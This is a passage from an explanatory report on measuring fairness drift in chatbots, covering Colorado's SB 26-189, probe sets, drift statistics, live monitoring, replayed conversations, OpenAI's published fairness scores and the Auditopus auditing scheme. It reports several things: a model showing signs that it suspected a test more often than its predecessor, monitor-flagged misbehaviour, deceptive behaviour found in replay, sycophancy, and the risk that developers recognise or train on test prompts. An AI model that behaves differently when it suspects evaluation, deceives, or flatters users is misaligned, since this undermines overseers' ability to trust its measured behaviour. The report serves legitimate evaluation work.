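The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* comes closest to Facchini's proposals on notice and records, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026. It replaces a 2024 act that was never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The new law drops that act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and its requirement that businesses set up risk management programmes (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*).

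The law applies to technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers must tell the businesses that use it about material updates "within a reasonable time". Updates include new versions and changes to default settings, so the rule covers some version drift. Developers must keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years. A person who receives an unfavourable decision can ask which version of the technology played a part in it. These rules would help an auditor know when to test again, but they don't require a new bias test.

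The state attorney general published draft rules on 6 October and has to adopt final ones by 1 January, so the details are still unsettled. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the final rules would come only shortly before the law takes effect.

Enforcement may also start after the law takes effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. According to the legal news site LawFuel, the suspension also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI doesn't have to file that request until the state has finished its rules.

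General chatbots can fall outside this law. It exempts technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, as long as nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit using its output for them. Colorado has a separate law on conversational AI services, HB 26-1263, and the October draft contains rules for both laws.

None of the rules on hiring tools, high-risk systems or consequential decisions requires anyone to check whether a general chatbot still treats its users equally after an update.

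## How is a change over time detected in a live system?

Three methods can reveal fairness drift. A tester can rerun a fixed set of prompts. A company can also track how real conversations turn out for different groups, or run old conversations through a new model before releasing it. Outsiders are mostly limited to the first method because the other two require the company's records.

### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

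A probe set is a fixed collection of matched prompts that a tester runs repeatedly. The tester runs it on a schedule, perhaps every week, to catch unannounced changes, and also whenever the model, the system prompt or the memory feature is known to have changed. Any of these changes can alter a gap. For instance, a new memory feature may pass the model a name that it didn't receive before.

The prompts, names, settings and scoring have to stay the same between runs. The judge that scores the answers is the hardest part to hold constant, because it is usually a model too, and companies retire models. Testers should save every answer so that a new judge can rescore the old ones. They can also run the probe set on an open-weight model on their own computer. Its weights never change, so if its gap changes by more than chance would explain, the test caused the change.

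A change in the test can easily look like a change in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's safety tests, gave GPT-5.4 a score of 62.6% on HealthBench, a test of health advice. By the time of the GPT-5.5 card a month later, OpenAI had updated the way it ran HealthBench. In the later card, which lists both models under the updated test, GPT-5.4 scored 55.7% before an adjustment for length, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.4%. Comparing GPT-5.5's score with GPT-5.4's original score would suggest a fall of about 4 points, but the scores from the updated test show a rise of nearly 3.

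Probe sets can also become less reliable over time, because developers may train on published prompts and a company could recognise an identical batch that arrives every Monday. A tester can keep some prompts private and replace a few at a time, running the old and new ones together once so that earlier and later results can be compared.

### Is the change larger than chance?

Fairness drift is a difference of differences: the later gap between two groups' scores minus the earlier gap. Anything that raises or lowers both groups' scores equally, such as a general improvement in the model, cancels out.

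Suppose a gap grows from 1.0 point to 2.5 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.5. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a measurement. Both errors affect the change, so:

standard error of the change = √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

z = (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ 0.71 ≈ 2.1

A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value here is about 0.03, so the change is significant if the tester is tracking only this gap. If she is tracking 20 gaps, for different groups and tasks, the Bonferroni correction raises the required z to about 3.0, and the change is no longer significant. It would be significant if both standard errors fell to about 0.35, which would take roughly twice as many answers in each round.

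Detecting a change in a gap also takes more data than detecting a gap of the same size. When a chatbot's answers are 80% accurate, detecting a 2-point change in the gap takes about 12,600 independent answers per group in each round, twice as many as detecting a 2-point gap.

Reusing prompts and names makes the comparison more precise, because any odd association the model has always had with a name like "Greg" affects both rounds and cancels out. The tester still has to allow for similarities between answers about the same name, as Facchini did, because new associations don't cancel out.

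### Control charts and running totals

A single earlier result makes a poor baseline, because it may have been unusually high or low. A control chart instead compares each new measurement with a long-run average, and usually flags any that is more than three standard deviations away. Factories have used this method for about a century.

Suppose a gap has averaged 1.0 point over many weeks, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Alarm limits set three standard deviations from the average are then −0.5 and 2.5 points. If the weekly results follow a bell curve and nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 checks, or once in seven years of weekly testing. With 20 independent gaps on the chart, a false alarm occurs about every four months.

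The chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the true gap rises from 1.0 to 1.5, a weekly check takes 44 weeks on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum is faster because it adds up small excesses:

new total = old total + this week's gap − 1.0 − 0.25

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The 0.25 is an allowance for chance variation, set at half the smallest lasting change the tester wants to detect. She raises an alarm when the total passes 2.5, which is five standard deviations.

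| Week | Gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.30 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.85, alarm |

None of these gaps would have triggered an alarm on the ordinary chart. The cumulative sum takes about ten weeks on average to detect a lasting rise of half a point. The tester keeps a second total for downward changes, since a gap can also shrink or reverse.

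Sequential tests let a tester look at the results as they arrive and stop as soon as they are clear. If she instead uses an ordinary test, checks for significance at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

One sequential test uses only the pairs of answers in which exactly one is correct. Suppose groups A and B used to get the correct answer equally often in such pairs, and the tester wants to know whether A now gets it in 60% of them. She starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 each time A gets the correct answer and by 0.8 each time B does. These factors are 60% and 40% divided by 50%. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often she checks. If A's share has risen to 60%, the score takes about 150 such pairs on average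 to reach 20. If one pair in ten is of this kind, the test needs about 1,500 pairs in total to detect a gap of 2 percentage points, compared with about 1,950 for a test with a fixed sample.

### Has the model behind the name changed?

Because a large probe set is expensive to run every day, testers can use a cheaper check for any change in the model's behaviour, whether or not it concerns fairness. They repeatedly send a short prompt with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a colour", and record how often each answer appears. If "blue" makes up 60 of 100 answers one week and 40 of 100 the next, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 200. With dozens of such prompts, testers can detect fairly subtle changes, as long as they correct for the number of comparisons.

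This check can reveal an unannounced change, but it can't show whether a gap has changed, because a new model may word its answers differently and still treat everyone alike. An alarm is therefore a reason to run the full probe set.

She also needs to know how much the service varies on an ordinary day. A service whose configuration varies from call to call, like the one Bellibatlu and colleagues used, might constantly set off a sensitive alarm. A check through the API won't detect a new system prompt or memory feature in the app.

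### Watching real conversations

Hospitals can track fairness in live use because they record patients' race and sex and later learn whether a prediction was right. Davis and colleagues used such records to find fairness drift in models that predict complications after surgery. They trained the models on data from 2013, then compared leaving them unchanged with updating them to maintain overall performance. Updating affected overall performance more than it affected the gaps between groups. When a gap had drifted, updating sometimes closed it and sometimes widened it. These models assess patients and don't talk to users, but the result is a reason not to assume that better average performance means smaller gaps.

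A chatbot company usually doesn't know which group a user belongs to or whether an answer was right. It can count thumbs-up ratings, refusals and requests for a new answer, or have a model score the conversations. To compare groups, it has to ask users about themselves or infer their group from their names and writing.

When a program infers which group each user belongs to, a change in the program's accuracy can look like a change in the chatbot. Suppose two groups are the same size, the true gap in satisfaction between them is 5 points, and the program labels 80% of each group's users correctly. One-fifth of the users in each labelled group then belong to the other group, so the measured gap is only 3 points. If the company later improves the program's accuracy to 90%, the measured gap rises to 4 points, although the chatbot treats everyone as it did before.

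Feedback can mislead in a similar way because few users give any. Suppose 80% of users in both groups are satisfied. In group A, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating, but in group B dissatisfied users are twice as likely to leave one. Satisfaction among those who leave ratings will be 80% in group A and 67% in group B. Redesigning the feedback button could therefore change the gap by changing who uses it. Users who give up on the chatbot also disappear from the data, which can make a badly served group look more satisfied over time.

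Privacy is another obstacle, because inferring people's race or religion from their chats creates sensitive information they may never have chosen to share. A company can limit the risk by keeping only group totals, but then it has less detail for investigating an alarm.

Outsiders can't see who is using the chatbot. Raman and colleagues recommend that model providers disclose whom they serve, or at least reveal enough for external researchers to study how development decisions affect fairness.

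### When the questions change and the chatbot doesn't

Monitoring can raise a false alarm even with perfect group labels and complete feedback. Suppose 90% of users in each group are satisfied with answers to coding questions and 70% with answers to medical questions. If group A asks mostly about coding and group B starts asking more medical questions, group B's overall satisfaction falls even though its satisfaction with each topic hasn't changed.

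| | Coding share, A | Satisfied, A | Coding share, B | Satisfied, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 86% | 50% | 80% | 6 points |
| After | 80% | 86% | 30% | 76% | 10 points |

Group B's figure falls from 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80 to 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76. The gap between the groups has grown by two-thirds, even though the model hasn't changed and treats both groups the same on every subject.

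A change in the mix of questions can also hide real harm. Suppose satisfaction with medical answers falls from 70% to 40% in group B only, while satisfaction with coding answers stays at 90% and coding questions rise from 50% to 80% of the group's total. Group B's overall satisfaction is still 80% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40), and the gap between the groups stays at 6 points.

As with matched prompts, the fix is to compare the groups within each subject, then average the results using the same fixed weights for both groups. If coding and medicine each count for half, both groups score 80% before and after, so the false alarm disappears. In the second case, group B drops to 65%, which reveals the harm. The subjects have to be fairly narrow, because a single "medical" category has the same problem on a smaller scale if one group asks about colds and the other about cancer.

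A company can also run an A/B test, randomly giving some users the old model and others the new one over the same period. Both sets of users should ask a similar mix of questions, so if the gap between groups of users changes with the model, the model is the more likely cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy was 69% lower than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users. OpenAI could separate these two groups because it knows who pays, but it has no comparable record of users' race or dialect.

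Rare problems are hard to measure this way. A test needs about 23,500 conversations on each side to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that its live measurements of unwanted answers in sensitive conversations had wide error bars, because such answers were rare and the A/B tests relatively small. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on a fixed set of difficult conversations. It did slightly better in live use, though that result was uncertain. A company needs both measurements, because the fixed set was close to a worst case and live traffic shows how often a problem occurs in ordinary use.

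### Replaying old conversations before release

In live traffic, each user gets one answer to a request, so the data can't show what the same person would have received under another name. A company can find out by replaying stored requests with the name changed. It can also do this before a release, so that it can fix problems before they reach users.

OpenAI tried replay as a pre-release check on GPT-5.4. It removed identifying details from conversations broadly representative of recent use of GPT-5.2 Thinking, then had GPT-5.4 write a new last answer for each. An automatic system labelled the new answers. From these labels, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's answers would comply with its harassment policy, which means about one violation in 2,100 answers.

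The card lists several limits. Users' conversations change over time, and so do the systems that process and label them. OpenAI can't faithfully recreate every setting where people use the model. The estimates cover only the model, without the product's other safeguards. In earlier research, the company could predict whether problems would become much more common, which is much less precise than detecting a change of a point or two.

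OpenAI used replay again for GPT-5.5 and found further problems. When it replayed conversations through GPT-5.4, the rates of deceptive behaviour differed from those in GPT-5.4's actual answers, even though the model and the kind of conversation were the same. OpenAI concluded that the estimates were probably biased. It also suspected that removing identifying details had caused some answers to be wrongly flagged as containing invented facts, possibly more often for one model than for the other.

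Putting the old model through the same replay as the new one removes much of this bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. The monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

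The cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra report replay for prohibited content, deception or misbehaviour in coding, but none reports it for fairness. OpenAI's original study of user names replayed real first messages under different names, so the company has already used replay to test fairness. In a pre-release fairness check, the old and new models could each answer every stored request under two names. The four answers to each request would show how much the difference between names changed from the old model to the new one (a difference of differences).

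Stripping out identifying details would remove users' own names, which the tester wants to replace with chosen ones anyway. Dialect and personal details left in the text could still conflict with those names.

### OpenAI's published fairness score

A reader who wants to know whether ChatGPT's treatment of users is changing can look for a score in OpenAI's system cards, but the record is patchy. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 reported only BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, in its section on fairness. The GPT-5.1 addendum of November 2025 had no bias test. In March 2026, the GPT-5.4 card reported a first-person fairness score, and the GPT-5.5 card in April gave values for four models:

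| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

In this test, a user says "Hi" and gives a name typical of men or of women. After the model replies with a greeting, the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o then rates the differences between the answers for harmful stereotypes.

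The table is poor evidence of any trend. The score fell by about 31% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, then rose by about 27% with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two.

The choice of prompts causes a more serious problem. OpenAI built the test from more than 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. A newer model may have lost those biases and gained others that the prompts don't reveal, so the score could improve while users encounter different stereotypes. A fixed set of test prompts needs some chosen without regard to an older model's failures, and new ones drawn from current use.

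OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary use and divides the result by 10 to estimate the rate in everyday chats. That ratio may not hold for later models. If the score is a share of answers, GPT-5.5's 0.0112 means about 1.1%, more than ten times the rate that Eloundou and colleagues found for random English requests in 2024. The two tests use different prompts and present the name differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that ChatGPT has become more biased. The score is therefore more useful for comparing models in one card than for estimating what users experience.

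The score also covers only gender and harmful stereotypes. It would not show whether a model gave less accurate answers to speakers of a dialect or refused more requests from less educated users. Keeping GPT-4o as the judge makes the results easier to compare over time, but researchers checked its agreement with people on answers from 2024 models.

OpenAI ran the test again for GPT-5.6 but published the result only as a chart, in a June 2026 card. The GPT-6 Astra card from September has no section on bias, and its references don't include the study of user names. In that card, OpenAI also warns against comparing the safety results directly with scores in earlier cards, because the company's policies, judges and data change.

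Anthropic's 2025 system cards contain no equivalent series. They report BBQ and a test of political even-handedness, which compares answers to requests from opposing political positions. Neither test measures whether a user's name, dialect or background changes the quality of the help.

Independent researchers haven't produced a regular series of tests. The large studies of how chatbots treat users, such as those by Kearney and colleagues and by Tonneau and colleagues, each tested models at only one point in time. Facchini repeated an audit, but it examined how the model judged founders, not how it treated users. The OpenAI scores come closer to a public record of fairness to users over time, but the company tests its own models and decides when to publish.

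### Could many organisations share an audit?

A single organisation may struggle to collect enough realistic prompts for a regular audit. Hospitals, employers and community groups each have some, but often can't share them because they contain private information. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes Auditopus, a system in which many auditors test the same model and exchange only counts, not the prompts.

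Their method applies to a model that gives yes-or-no decisions, for example on whether a comment is toxic. Each auditor reports four numbers: how many cases it tested from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a "yes". The auditors add up these counts and calculate the gap from the totals:

gap = total "yes" for A ÷ total cases for A − total "yes" for B ÷ total cases for B

Averaging the auditors' separate gaps can give a very different result from pooling their cases. Suppose one auditor has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, and the model answers "yes" to half of each group's cases. A second auditor has 10 from A and 90 from B, and the model answers "yes" to a tenth of each group's cases. Both auditors find no gap, but the combined rates are 46% for A and 14% for B. Those rates correctly describe the whole collection, but the 32-point gap comes entirely from how each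 group's cases are split between the auditors. As with coding and medicine, a change in the auditors' cases could look like a change in the model.

Cheating is also easy when auditors share only counts. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, the model labelled comments about Muslims as toxic 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. Adding two dishonest auditors who reported invented counts made the model pass as fair.

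To prevent this, Auditopus divides the audit into rounds and limits how many cases an auditor can add in each. Honest auditors' results should stay consistent because they draw from the same collection every time, while dishonest auditors have to keep adjusting their counts to cancel out everyone else's. Each honest auditor therefore gives less weight to any other auditor whose new counts don't fit that auditor's earlier ones. On average, this reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no very or moderately unfair model passed as fair.

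Nearly fair models were the hardest to audit, because a small distortion can change the verdict. Many of the gaps between chatbot users are only a few points wide, so chatbot audits would often face this difficulty. The participants would also need to agree on how to reduce a long answer to a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether it was correct.

Auditopus isn't designed for a model that changes during the audit. If an update between two rounds changed the fairness gap, even honest auditors' counts would stop matching their earlier ones, and the system might discount those counts as suspicious. To track fairness over time, the auditors would probably have to finish auditing one version, then start again with a clean history for the next.
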